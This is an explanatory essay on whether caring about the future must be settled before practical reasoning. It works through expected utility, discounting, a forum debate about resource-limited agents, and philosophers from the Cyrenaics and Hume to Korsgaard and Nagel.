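# Whether caring about the future must be settled before deciding how to act

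## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Most choices have effects at more than one time. An agent is anything that picks between options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. It can give the later effects of a choice full weight, reduced weight or no weight, and economists and philosophers have long argued about which is right. A narrower, underlying question is where this weight comes from. On one view, it is a basic value that an agent must have before it can work out how to act. On the opposing view, limited resources are enough by themselves to make agents indifferent to the future, because looking ahead takes time and effort.

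A thirty-year-old machinist works without ear protectors, and the noise will destroy much of her hearing by the time she is sixty. Perhaps she does not care what happens to her at sixty, or perhaps she cares a good deal but has never worked out what the noise is doing to her. Her behaviour on the factory floor looks the same in both cases. A free, reliable forecast from a doctor would reveal the difference, because it would give her a reason to put the ear protectors on only if she cares.

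### Utility, ends and means

Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to an agent, and its unit is the util. Final values (also called "terminal", "basic" or "fundamental" values) are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Instrumental values are the things she wants because of what they lead to, such as ear protectors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a small worked case in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone's sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1, and the outcome in which she dies has utility 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

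EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

So giving the drug scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and the agent gives the drug. Suppose she comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia. The drug then loses its value for her, but she values her sister's life as much as before. Given a fixed utility function, instrumental values depend on beliefs about facts.

An agent can give less weight to a later outcome in two parts of this formula. The reduction belongs in the probabilities if she cares less about the outcome because it may never happen, and in the utilities if she cares less just because it is later. Much of the dispute is about which kind of reduction is occurring when somebody ignores the future, and whether one kind can turn into the other.

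### Discounting and its look-alikes

The discount factor is the number by which an agent multiplies the value of a util for each period of delay. If the factor is D, a util that arrives after t periods counts D^t times as much as one that arrives immediately. An agent with a factor of 1 doesn't discount the future, and an agent with a factor of 0 is indifferent to everything later.

Suppose an agent can have 10 utils now or 11 utils in twenty years. If her yearly discount factor is 1, she waits. If it is 0.99, the later 11 utils are worth about 9.0 to her today, and if it is 0.95, about 3.9, so in either case she takes the 10. The break-even factor is roughly 0.995, so a discount of half a percent a year is enough to change her choice. Small differences in the discount factor therefore matter a lot over long spans.

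The word "util" can be misleading because some people define it to cover all of an agent's preferences, including those about timing. Under that definition, 11 utils are better than 10 whenever they arrive, so discounting utils makes no sense. But someone who would rather help this year than next still has a time preference, which is now included in the count of utils. Measuring utils by what an outcome is worth when it occurs, and applying a separate discount factor, keeps that preference visible.

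Pure time preference is caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, after allowing for risk, growth and every other difference. For example, a donor can give a year of clean water to a poor family now or to a similar family next year. Both families will survive either way, neither year of clean water has further benefits, and the donor won't get another chance to help. If she still prefers to help the earlier family, she has a pure time preference. Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or a harm is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. Someone who holds this view would be indifferent between helping the two families.

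Economists have not always distinguished between the reasons a person might care less about the future. In a survey of the discounted-utility model, the standard economic model of choice over time, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for utility sooner over utility later. So a person could discount the future heavily because it is uncertain and have no time preference.

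The dispute centres on two conditions, fundamental indifference and neglect. An agent is fundamentally indifferent to later outcomes if they have no weight among her basic values. She neglects them if she cares about them but fails to take them into account because predicting them takes a lot of effort or is unreliable. Her planning horizon is how far ahead she computes the consequences of her options, and she either neglects or does not care about whatever lies past it. An observer often can't tell which from her behaviour alone.

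As-if discounting is behaviour that looks like pure time preference but has another cause. The online discussion *What information can be derived about utility functions from behavior?* describes investors who value gains and losses at different dates exactly in line with market rates of return. They might value gains at each date intrinsically, in ratios that already matched what the market rate would later turn out to be. Or they might want some good in the distant future, and prefer money early because it can earn a return until they buy that good. Both explanations predict the same investments. Neither is quite believable as psychology or history, but the second, instrumental one comes closer, and it involves no pure time preference.

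### The exchange

Around the start of 2011, two people argued about this question in the comments of an internet forum. Neither proved anything, they often talked past each other, and by the end one was asking the other to go away. Still, their two positions became clear, and each contains something the other lacks.

The defender of resource limits argued that prediction takes resources, so no agent can work out all the possible futures that could follow from a choice. She has to stop somewhere and roughly estimate the value of the situation she has reached. She typically gives no value to events beyond that point because she never foresaw them. With more ability and resources, she looks further ahead and becomes more future-oriented. He took this to be a general principle for all kinds of agents, with chess programs as his favourite example, and concluded that resource limits lead to indifference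 towards the future.

His opponent disagreed with almost every part of this, holding that how much one cares about the future comes entirely before any question of how to get what one cares about. The opponent also argued that the defender had the explanation backwards, since people's indifference is the reason they don't bother to predict, not the result. An agent who runs short of computing power need not ignore the later future, because she can switch to a less accurate method that needs less computation and still covers the whole span. Even a rough estimate of a lifetime's happiness has to cover the whole lifetime. Somebody who only added up the next few years would never put up with school for the sake of a good income later on.

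The defender answered that resource limits make such estimates bad and also stop the agent from replacing them with better ones. A sensible agent limits both how many possibilities she considers and how far she follows them. This seems right for some problems and wrong for others. In chess, all the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of computing, and each further move takes more computation than the last. The opponent was thinking of problems with chance built in, such as a go player in a coffee shop who wins a known share of his games forever. One formula gives his expected result for any date, so the far future takes no more computation than next week. The defender granted that the world contains both kinds of problem.

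They also differed over what a theory of choice should cover. Standard decision theory assumes an agent who knows everything that follows logically from what she knows. Reasoning takes such an agent no time or effort, so the theory cannot accommodate the kind of neglect the defender had in mind. The opponent expected the assumption to be very hard to relax. The defender considered a working program that makes decisions with limited resources a sufficient model.

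The disagreement was narrower than the tone suggests. Both accepted that an agent can have discounting among her basic values. The defender thought such an agent would be fairly easy to build, by adding a term for discounting to her final values. He also thought some animals had probably evolved that way, though his own discounting looked wholly instrumental to him. His opponent settled on the claim only that not all discounting by rational, moral agents is instrumental. Neither wanted to write instrumental considerations into an agent's basic values. The defender's practical reason was that foresight varies with circumstances, so an agent with a fixed allowance for poor foresight among her values would keep ignoring the future after her foresight had improved.

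They also agreed that discounting for the risk of death is not fundamental. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the agent dies or the expected good is lost. If it is 5% a year, a benefit that the agent must be alive to receive has the same expected value as a certain benefit with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit twenty years away keeps about 36% of its value. If the agent is a motorcycle racer who gives up racing and her hazard rate drops to 1%, the same benefit keeps about 82%, though she cares about the future as much as before. When her options affect her chance of dying, a fixed discount factor does not describe her choices correctly. The defender proposed testing whether discounting is instrumental by checking whether it adjusts when the risk changes.

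One exchange shows how easily the two kinds are confused. The opponent argued that a decision maker should take more interest in next year's water shortage than in the one the year after, partly because she has an extra year to deal with the later one. The defender rightly called this instrumental. It is a reason to work on the nearer shortage first, but not a reason to think that the people affected by the later one matter less. The opponent replied that he had offered such cases only as analogies to explain why somebody might discount at the fundamental level.

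Earlier writers made related arguments more carefully. The idea that reasoning about means starts from ends it does not itself supply is usually traced to David Hume in the eighteenth century. On the risk of losing the future good, Mintz-Woo (2019) defends a utility discount rate based on probability. For readers who already accept discounting for probability, he offers a principled way to set the rate without inferring it from people's observed choices. He makes a stronger argument against readers who would instead list every outcome with its value and probability and calculate the sum explicitly. He argues that discounting accounts better for a special class of outcomes. The forum discussion did not get as far as comparing discounting with explicit calculation.

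### Three claims

Part of the quarrel was about words. The defender counted ignoring what lies past the planning horizon as a form of temporal discounting, and his opponent did not. Calling it neglect, and calling the behaviour that results as-if discounting, removes that part. What remains is three claims that the opponent made more or less in one breath:

- The priority claim: an agent must have a weight on the future before she can rank her options.
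- The non-derivation claim: instrumental considerations can never produce fundamental indifference.
- The direction claim: agents fail to predict because they are indifferent, and do not become indifferent by failing to predict.

One can accept any of these and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

The priority claim concerns logical order, so it is no objection that a person may discover how much she cares about her old age only when she faces a choice about it. A rewarding counterexample would be a pair of options she can rank without first settling how much weight to give the future. For instance, an option that gives 5 utils now and 5 later beats one that gives 3 now and 3 later, for any weight from zero upwards. The claim therefore has to be limited to choices that trade the sooner against the later, where it looks much easier to defend. A more serious threat would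 be a successful argument that reason fixes the weight, for instance that every rational agent must be temporally neutral. The weight would still enter the ranking, but it would no longer be a basic value that agents may have or lack.

A counterexample to the non-derivation claim would be an agent who starts with some weight on later outcomes, reasons only about drawbacks and probabilities, and ends up with no weight on those outcomes among her basic values. The machinist who never looked into the noise is not a counterexample, since she still cares about her hearing when the doctor's forecast arrives. A person whose dread of old age is ruining her life is a harder case. She might decide that she would be better off not caring and successfully train herself out of it. Instrumental reasoning would then have produced real indifference. A defender of the claim can answer that the reasoning caused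 her indifference without justifying it, because it showed that not caring about her later years would be useful, not that those years are worth nothing. The same answer covers animals in which natural selection might have left out concern for the future to save the resources foresight requires. This answer seems fair, but it limits the non-derivation claim to what an agent can validly conclude from her existing values. As a claim about how indifference can arise, it is probably false.

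The direction claim is the weakest. A single agent who cares about the future and still doesn't predict it would refute the claim as a general one, even though an agent who gives the future no weight has no reason to predict it. Suppose that finding out about the noise would take the machinist 2 utils of effort, with an even chance that the answer would change what she does and leave her 10 utils better off in thirty years. With a discount factor of 1, the expected gain is 5 utils, and she finds out. With a yearly factor of 0.95, the gain shrinks to about 1.1 utils, and she doesn't. So far this favours the opponent, because her weight on the future decides whether she looks. But if the factor is 1 again and the effort is 6 utils, the effort exceeds the expected gain, and she doesn't look even though she gives her hearing at sixty the same weight as her hearing today.

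Whether an agent looks ahead depends on both how much she cares about the future and how many resources prediction takes, and either can be the reason she does not. The defender of resource limits was right that those limits alone can stop an agent from predicting, but wrong to call the result indifference if that word describes her values. Supporting the opponent's view that indifference explains the failure to predict would require evidence of agents who still do not look ahead when prediction is easy and reliable, and who do not act on a forecast when given one.

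## Conceptual analysis: what reasoning about means takes for granted

In the forum exchange, the opponent asserted the priority claim without arguing for it. One argument for it is that instrumental reasoning starts from values the reasoner already has. *Rationality, instrumental* (2012), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines people as instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. The definition leaves open whether she should give up smoking, and how much the health of her lungs in thirty years should count against a cigarette today.

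The argument goes like this:

1. Instrumental reasoning ranks acts by their effects.
2. The effects of an act come after the act.
3. To rank effects that fall at different times, an agent needs weights for those times.
4. An instrumental argument for a weight shows that the weight serves something else she values, and she must already give weight to that.
5. A chain of such arguments cannot go on forever or loop back to its start.
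6. So the chain ends in a weight that is not instrumental, and the agent must have it before she can rank her options.

Most of these premises need some repair, and the repairs make the conclusion weaker than it looks.

### Acts without later effects

An agent can reason about means without considering any effects. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) describes somebody who might want to run two miles for its own sake, for her health, or for exercise. Only health is an effect of the run. The run is itself exercise, so Schmidtz calls it a "constitutive" end when she wants it for that reason. The argument can allow for such cases by covering only reasoning about the effects of acts, which is the only kind in dispute here.

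The claim that effects come after acts has small exceptions too. A person leaning on a door holds it shut while she leans. People also have desires about the past. In *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, O'Keefe (2002) imagines hearing that a hurricane has killed many people near his parents' home and wanting his parents not to have been among the dead. No act can serve that desire, so instrumental reasoning does not apply to it. O'Keefe also points out that even reaching for a glass of water involves concern for the future, though only for the next few seconds.

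An agent who gave zero weight to everything after the moment of choice would judge each act only by how much she valued doing it. Acts she valued equally would tie, whatever their consequences. If her kitchen were on fire, she would have no more reason to put the fire out than to watch it, unless she enjoyed one of them more. She wouldn't prefer to do nothing either, since that would be another of the tied options. But if effort were unpleasant while it lasted, she would choose the easiest act. She would leave a glass of water on the table even though she was thirsty, because the relief would come after the reaching.

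One can soften this by letting "the present" cover a few seconds, so that she reaches for the glass but doesn't walk to the tap to fill it. She also has no reason to protect her indifference. If somebody offered her a painless treatment that would make her care about the future from tomorrow on, she would have no more reason to accept it than to refuse it.

Total indifference to the future is much stranger than a carefree life, because even someone who shops for tonight's dinner cares about something later. When people call somebody indifferent to the future, they usually mean that she cares only about the next day or year, or that her concern for the future is very weak. The best-known philosophical defenders of living for the moment were probably indifferent only in this looser sense.

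### The Cyrenaics

The Cyrenaics were followers of Aristippus of Cyrene, a contemporary of Socrates, whose grandson turned their views into a system. Most ancient Greek ethical writers agreed that happiness was the highest good but disagreed about what it was. The Cyrenaics held that the highest good was particular pleasure, such as the pleasure of this drink now. They thought happiness was only the collection of a person's particular pleasures, and worth choosing only because of them. They advised against giving up present pleasures for greater ones later. According to the ancient writer Athenaeus, Aristippus said that past and future pleasures were nothing to him, since the past no longer exists and the future doesn't exist yet and is "unclear".

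Scholars disagree about why the Cyrenaics held this view, which hedonism alone doesn't explain. Julia Annas traces their rejection of happiness as the end to a "maximizing" model of rationality, on which the rational act is the one that produces the most pleasure. O'Keefe answers that somebody who wants the most pleasure should plan for it. Socrates recommends such planning in Plato's *Protagoras*. He compares near pleasures to near objects, which look bigger than they are, and proposes an art of measurement to correct the illusion.

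Terence Irwin's explanation is that the Cyrenaics did not believe in a self that continues through time. If the person who wakes up ill and penniless tomorrow isn't me, I have no reason to save money for him. Irwin admits that he has no direct evidence for this, and O'Keefe gives good reasons to doubt it. The Cyrenaics accepted that there is such a thing as the happiness of a life, which is odd if they thought no self lasts through a life. They also liked shocking people and coining new expressions, and hostile writers liked to report it. If they had denied that Aristippus today is the same person as Aristippus yesterday, someone would probably have recorded it.

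Voula Tsouna interprets the Cyrenaics as closer to the Greek mainstream. She thinks they aimed at happiness as well as present pleasure, because a pleasure doesn't last and one needs a pleasurable life to have it again and again. O'Keefe objects that this conflicts with reports that they advised against pursuing future pleasures. He offers two interpretations of his own, one of which develops hers.

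On O'Keefe's "conservative" interpretation of the Cyrenaics, future pleasures count fully once they arrive, but planning for them is self-defeating because the planner worries and toils so much that she ends up with less pleasure than someone who enjoys whatever is at hand. On his "radical" interpretation, what is good for a person at a given time depends on what she desires at that time. She mostly desires things close at hand, so those are her good. For example, O'Keefe's father worried less about the cancer he might get from smoking in ten years than about the corns on his feet. Socrates would call this a mistake in measurement. The radical Cyrenaic would admit that the cancer will be much worse than the corns, but deny that this makes it irrational to worry more about the corns.

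The evidence is so thin that the choice of interpretation can depend on a single word. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote about the lives of the philosophers, reports that the Cyrenaics found accumulating the pleasures that produce happiness "most disagreeable". One manuscript has an extra "not", which makes it disagreeable to accumulate pleasures that do *not* produce happiness. That reading would favour the conservative interpretation, but most editors leave the word out. O'Keefe leans towards the radical interpretation, partly because one later group of Cyrenaics said that life as a whole has no definite end and each action has its own, but he doesn't consider the matter closed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the school likewise lists personal identity, self-defeating concern and present preferences as possible explanations.

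O'Keefe's two interpretations match the two positions in the forum exchange quite well. The conservative Cyrenaic has temporally neutral basic values but practical reasons not to look ahead. She resembles the forum defender's agent, especially if "unclear" means that the effects of one's actions are too uncertain to be worth planning for. O'Keefe finds that reason weak in most cases, because people often know the probabilities well enough to see that waiting is worthwhile. The radical Cyrenaic gives the future little weight to begin with. One could tell them apart by offering each a large pleasure next year for a small sacrifice today, with delivery certain and no planning or worry required. The conservative Cyrenaic would accept, while the radical one would accept only if she wanted next year's pleasure enough now.

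Neither Cyrenaic uses practical reasoning to get from concern for the future to fundamental indifference. The conservative one has practical reasons but never stops caring. The radical one argues for going by present desires because people can know their own experiences but not human nature, so they cannot appeal to human nature to find out what is good for them. But this argument doesn't determine what she desires. As O'Keefe says, following the modern philosopher David Gauthier, someone who now cares about her later well-being has good reason on this view to save and plan. The radical Cyrenaic gives the future little weight because of her desires, and the argument only gives her no reason to correct this.

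### How much of the weight a choice needs

An agent needs weights to rank effects only in some choices, and even then she rarely needs exact ones. She needs none when one option gives more at every date. For example, both a Cyrenaic and a strict believer in temporal neutrality would prefer 5 utils now and 6 later to 4 now and 5 later.

Sometimes an agent can choose between two options knowing only a little about her weights, even though neither option is better at every date. Suppose C gives 3 utils this year, 1 next year and 2 the year after, while D gives 1, 2 and 2. If she knows only that none of her weights is negative and that she never gives a later util more weight than an earlier one, she can choose C. Its running total is higher every year (3, 4 and 6, against 1, 3 and 5 for D), and D's gain next year cannot outweigh a larger loss this year that counts at least as much. She doesn't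 need to know whether her concern falls off over time, or how quickly.

To choose between 10 utils now and 11 in twenty years, she does need to know whether her discount rate is above or below about 0.48% a year, the break-even rate at which a util in twenty years is worth 10/11 of a util now. An agent who is sure that her rate is at least 1% can take the 10 without deciding between 1% and 5%. She also doesn't need a weight for year seven or year forty, since neither option has any effect then.

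With a vague weight, she can therefore rank some pairs of options but not others. Suppose she is confident only that a util in twenty years is worth between 0.7 and 0.95 of a util now. She will give up 10 utils now for 20 then, because even at 0.7 the later utils are worth 14 to her. She won't give up 10 now for 10.2 then, because even at 0.95 the later utils are worth less than 9.7. She can't rank 10 now against 11 then, because the later utils could be worth more or less than 10 to her.

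She can still choose. Schmidtz discusses a man who wants a car and finds none that is clearly the best. At some point, further searching is no longer worthwhile, so it becomes rational to pick one. He thinks people often settle on careers this way, then grow into the one they picked. In our example, the agent could take the 11 utils without having decided how much she cares about the far future, then come to care more about it because she is now waiting for something. So an agent doesn't always need a settled weight before she chooses, but she does need one, or a narrow enough range, before she can say that one option is better than the other. Even to judge that further hesitation isn't worthwhile, she must give some weight to the near future.

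Properly stated, the priority argument supports settling only as much about the weight we give the future as the choice depends on. That may be nothing, or it may be whether a discount rate is above or below 0.48%, but it is never a complete schedule of discount factors for all time.

### Whether the chain has to end

An instrumental argument for a weight has to appeal to something else the agent values. A novelist may care about her health at seventy only because she wants to finish a series of books. The weight she gives her health then depends on how much she cares about the books. If she cares about the books only because they will support her children, it depends in turn on how much she cares about the children, and so on.

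But such a chain need not end in a weight on time. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025), a survey of the philosophical arguments about caring when things happen, distinguishes a pure time bias from the wish for a life that gets better over time. Someone with that wish prefers the good parts of her life to come later because she cares about the shape of the whole, much as a person who wants to have children within marriage cares whether they arrive before or after the wedding. The conclusion of the priority argument should therefore be that the chain ends in a final value, which may or may not mention time, and that this value and the facts together determine how much later effects count.

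Schmidtz challenges the idea that the chain must end at all. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Kate chose surgery as a means to having a career, but she doesn't pursue it as a means to settling on one, since she has already done that. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to carry on once she stopped wanting prestige. Because she values surgery for its own sake, she can lose her teenage goal and remain just as devoted to surgery.

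A critic might say that nobody can choose an end for one reason and then pursue it for another. Schmidtz replies that whether people can do this is a question about human psychology, which definitions cannot answer. Cultivating a love of writing may have helped him get a university job, but he thinks it quite plausible that he will still want to write after he retires.

Schmidtz generalizes from cases like Kate's to a circle of reasons. People start with a biological desire to survive. They survive better if they have something to live for, so they have a reason to look for it. They find it by settling on careers, partners and causes, which become final ends. Survival is then a means to those ends as well as something they simply happen to want. Each choice in the circle has a reason, and no end remains merely given. Schmidtz compares the original desire to a launching pad, which is meant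 to be left behind.

This is a good answer to the claim that every system of values must rest forever on one unjustified value, but it is less effective against the priority claim. Going round the circle takes years, and at each step the person reasons from the ends she has then. Schmidtz accepts a version of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that a person cannot ask what to care about unless she already cares about something. So the premise that justifications cannot loop holds for a single choice, though not for a whole life. At seventeen, Kate cannot reason from the value that surgery will have for her at forty unless she already cares about having such values later.

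Schmidtz recalls that having no goal can be painful and that settling on one can be a relief. A student who cared only about the next few hours might choose medicine to relieve her anxiety, and end up caring about patients she won't meet for twenty years. Her reasoning about the near future would then have produced concern for the distant future, which counts against the view that the weight a person gives the future can never change for practical reasons. But she would still have needed to give some weight to the next few hours before she could reason this way.

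John Dewey, the American pragmatist philosopher, objected more generally to fixing ends before considering means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he thought people test a value judgement by living according to it and seeing whether the results are more satisfactory than those of the alternatives, not by appealing to a fixed point outside human conduct, such as pure reason or God's commands. People often learn what they care about this way. For example, a man who thinks he wants to retire early may find after six months at home that he doesn't.

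Concern for the future is hard to test this way, though. Suppose someone tries living for a year without caring what happens after it. She spends her savings, skips the dentist and enjoys herself. If she judges the experiment on its last day by how the year went, indifference will look good, because most of the harm hasn't happened yet. If she counts the later harm, she has already given it weight. Dewey's standard was the widest consequences for everyone, which plainly includes later ones. He could reply that this standard can itself be revised through a further experiment. That seems right, but whoever evaluates that experiment will also need a view about which results count. So people can revise any particular weight by looking at consequences, but they can't revise all the weights at once.

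### Causing, justifying and deriving indifference

The hardest case for the non-derivation claim is still the person who trains herself out of her dread of old age. Suppose she is thirty, and the dread will lower her welfare by 1 util a year for the next thirty years. Her concern also does a little good, because it makes her save some money that will be worth 4 utils to her after sixty. It cannot do more, because she has no idea what her old age will be like. With a discount factor of 1, she gains 30 utils by getting rid of the concern and loses 4, for a net gain of 26. She does the training, and it works.

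Nothing in her reasoning was foolish, but she never valued her old age at zero. She counted the 4 utils after sixty at their full worth, which is why the answer was 26 and not 30. Before the training begins, she also has a reason to lock some money into a pension she cannot touch later, since she won't bother to save after the training. If she had discovered that her years after sixty were worth nothing, the pension would be pointless.

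It helps to separate three things that might connect a piece of practical reasoning with a basic value:

- **Causing.** The reasoning leads to the agent's having the value. A blow to the head, a habit or natural selection could do the same.
- **Justifying.** The reasoning gives her a good reason, in terms of the ends she has now, to take on the value.
- **Deriving.** The value follows from the ends she has now together with the facts, so that she would be inconsistent if she kept those ends, accepted the facts and rejected the value.

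In the training case, the reasoning causes the indifference and justifies her decision to acquire it, but she cannot derive the indifference from the reasoning. On the evening before the training, she accepts every step of the calculation and still cares about her old age, without inconsistency. Schmidtz's conclusion allows for this, since he aims to show how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". The non-derivation claim still allows reasoning to cause a change in one's values or provide a good reason for it.

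The formula for expected utility shows why the derivation fails. Instrumental considerations concern how likely each outcome is if an agent acts in a certain way, and what else she would have to give up. They change the probabilities and add other outcomes to the sum, but they don't change the utility of the later outcome. If that outcome matters to her at all, it will affect her decision unless her choice makes no difference to its probability or she stops calculating before she reaches it. In either case, it becomes relevant again as soon as she learns of something she can do about it, as the machinist's hearing does after the doctor's forecast.

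Two kinds of agent look like exceptions. One is a man who saves for his old age only because saving gives him peace of mind today. If he finds a pill that gives him the same peace of mind, he can validly conclude that his old age no longer matters to his plans. But his old age was never among his basic values, so he was indifferent to it all along. The other is an agent whose basic values include a condition, for instance that she cares about future people only if she can foresee how her acts will affect them. When she learns that she cannot foresee this for anyone born after 2300, she can derive complete indifference to those people, but only because her values already included the condition. The defender in the forum exchange warned against designing agents this way. A person could still have such values, but they would come before any calculation about means.

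### Whether taking means commits an agent to lasting ends

So far the argument has treated instrumental reasoning as something an agent just does with whatever ends she has. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks why anyone is required to take the means to her ends. She argues that the usual rationalist answers cannot explain how this requirement could move anyone to act, and that the usual empiricist answers cannot explain how it could guide anyone. She grounds the requirement in the agent's autonomy, and argues that reason can require us to take means only if it also requires some ends.

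Wallace (2001) summarizes Korsgaard as treating a choice as a commitment. On her view, to choose something is to accept a kind of law about which features of one's circumstances give one reasons. Accepting that law commits one to the necessary means and to the Kantian moral law. Wallace calls this approach extremely ambitious.

If Korsgaard is right, the priority argument overlooks the fact that taking a means takes time. A woman who decides to run a marathon in October has to train in June, including on the many mornings when she would rather stay in bed. If her end lasts only as long as she feels like pursuing it, then on those mornings she has no end for the training to serve. A defender of Korsgaard's view can argue that she never had the end, since having an end includes holding on to it while taking the means. Anyone who reasons about means would then be committed to ends that last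 for some time, and so could not be wholly indifferent to the future.

Humeans, who trace reasons back to desires, can resist this. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) defends scepticism about a separate norm of instrumental reason. On the Humean view he describes, practical reasoning is just ordinary reasoning about facts in the service of desire. If the woman no longer wants to run the marathon by June, she has changed her mind and made no error about means.

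Another difficulty is how a commitment could create reasons at all. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) sets out the objection that if adopting an end gave a person a reason to take the means, she could create reasons simply by an act of will, which the paper calls an illegitimate form of bootstrapping. For example, a person who decided on a whim to care about her lawn in 2060 would thereby gain a reason to start saving for a gardener. Korsgaard's view that some ends are required seems to avoid this problem, because a required end doesn't depend on a whim. But her view needs an argument for the required ends, and that argument must go well beyond the observation that people take means to their ends.

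Even if having an end involves sticking to it, the commitment lasts only as long as the end does. Someone making tea is committed to an outcome about five minutes away, and a Cyrenaic who crosses town for a good dinner is committed to the evening. Both can do everything they set out to do and give no weight to their lives at sixty. Philosophers usually treat prudence, or concern for one's good over a whole life, as a requirement beyond taking the means to one's ends, and Korsgaard's abstract does too. Her argument about means would rule out only agents who care about nothing beyond the present instant, and almost no one is like that. To rule out the Cyrenaic, she would need to show that reason requires people to have their later good as an end.

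## Philosophical arguments on whether reason settles how much to care

Philosophers who think that reason requires concern for one's later good usually argue for it directly, whereas Korsgaard argues by way of reasoning about means. If they are right, an agent cannot choose how much weight to give the future, but she still needs that weight before she can reason about means. A cashier likewise needs the price of each item before she can add up a bill, whether the shopkeeper or the law sets the prices. The priority claim is only that the weight comes first, and whether the agent may choose it is a separate question.

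An example from Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* illustrates the main views on whether reason settles how much to care about the future. A man is offered one cookie now or two tomorrow, and he takes the one, mainly because he gets it sooner. He is then offered one cookie in seven days or two in eight, and he decides to wait for the two. Believers in temporal neutrality object to the first choice, because he took the smaller pleasure merely to have it sooner. Most economists object only to the combination, because in a week he will want to switch to the single cookie. Permissivists don't object to either choice or to the combination.

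### Hume and the permissive view

The permissive view usually goes back to Hume. In his *Treatise* (reproduced at Hume Texts Online), he says the understanding can condemn a passion only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve her end. Otherwise it is not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledg'd" rules out the error that Socrates described in the *Protagoras*, because Hume's person has measured the later good correctly and still prefers the smaller one. Hume can criticize the machinist for leaving off her ear protectors if she thinks the noise is harmless, but not if she knows what it will do and doesn't care.

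Many readers find a purely instrumental view of reason too permissive. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that under it, some plainly irresponsible or unstable behaviour is rational, and reports that many Hume scholars have therefore tried to show that Hume did not hold this view.

A Humean can still criticize some patterns of preference. Podgorski distinguishes preferences that are incoherent from preferences that merely lack supporting reasons. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is incoherent, because her preferences conflict. Someone who prefers apples to oranges and can't say why has no such conflict, so the only possible fault in her preference is that nothing justifies it.

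According to a popular argument, coherence constrains how concern for the future may decline over time. Podgorski imagines an agent who, on Monday, discounts Tuesday's pleasure by 50% relative to Monday's, and Wednesday's by 33% relative to Tuesday's. She will pay a small fee to swap 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday for 10 on Wednesday, since 10 units discounted by 33% are worth about 6.7. If she discounts in the same way on Tuesday, Wednesday's 10 units are then worth only 5 to her, so she pays another fee to swap back and ends up with her original 6 units, having paid two fees.

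This argument restricts the pattern of discounting but doesn't settle how much to care, since an agent who discounts by 99% a day, every day, never falls into the trap. Podgorski doubts that it shows even this much. The agent could avoid the second fee by becoming more patient on Tuesday, and people change their other preferences without being irrational, as when a new parent starts to care less about her career.

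### Temporal neutrality

Criticizing how much someone cares about the future requires a claim about what is worth caring about. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of consciousness than another. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, wrote almost the same thing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

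Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, included nearness in time among the things that determine a pleasure's value. *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019) explains that Sidgwick rejected this without argument. He thought it reasonable to disregard nearness except where it makes a pleasure more certain, which leaves room for ordinary caution. In terms of expected utility, he allowed delay to affect the probabilities but not the utilities.

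Several economists agreed with him. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that, after allowing for uncertainty, future pleasures and pains should affect people as strongly as present ones. Arthur Pigou blamed the preference for nearer pleasures on a defective "telescopic faculty". Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, and attributed it to weakness of imagination, though his mathematics could accommodate a discount rate. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, counts him among the founders of the standard discounting model but notes that he did not regard the discounting it permits as a standard for how people ought to choose.

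Sidgwick's principle is about moments in one person's life, while a nation's saving affects different people. A man who ruins his own old age for a brief pleasure may be foolish, but he isn't treating anyone else unfairly, whereas a government that sacrifices the next generation's welfare in a similar way may be treating that generation unfairly. One can therefore accept neutrality about time in one case and reject it in the other.

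The word "mere" also makes the principle weaker than it looks. Someone can agree that time alone is no reason to care less about what happens later, and still think that something that usually comes with the passage of time is a reason, such as the weakening of her ties to the person she will become. And calling the principle self-evident gives a Humean no reason to accept it.

### Nagel and reasons that last

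Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless, meaning that if a person will have a reason tomorrow to bring something about, she already has a reason today to promote it. For example, a woman who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to take lessons this week, whether or not she wants to. Nagel thought that someone who denied this would be failing to see the present as just one time among others that are equally real.

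A Humean can explain why the woman takes lessons by saying that she wants her trip to go well. Nagel answered that this desire needs an explanation, and that she has it because she recognizes a reason she will have later. This seems true of many prudent people, but it's less clear that someone without the desire has made a mistake. I can believe that strangers are as real as my sister and still care more about my sister. In the same way, a person can believe that next year is as real as today and still care more about today.

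Nagel's principle that later reasons count now would, if correct, rule out total indifference to the future, but he needs a further argument to show that later reasons count in full. A person could accept that a reason she will have next year gives her a reason today and still give it nine-tenths of the weight, a discount factor of 0.9.

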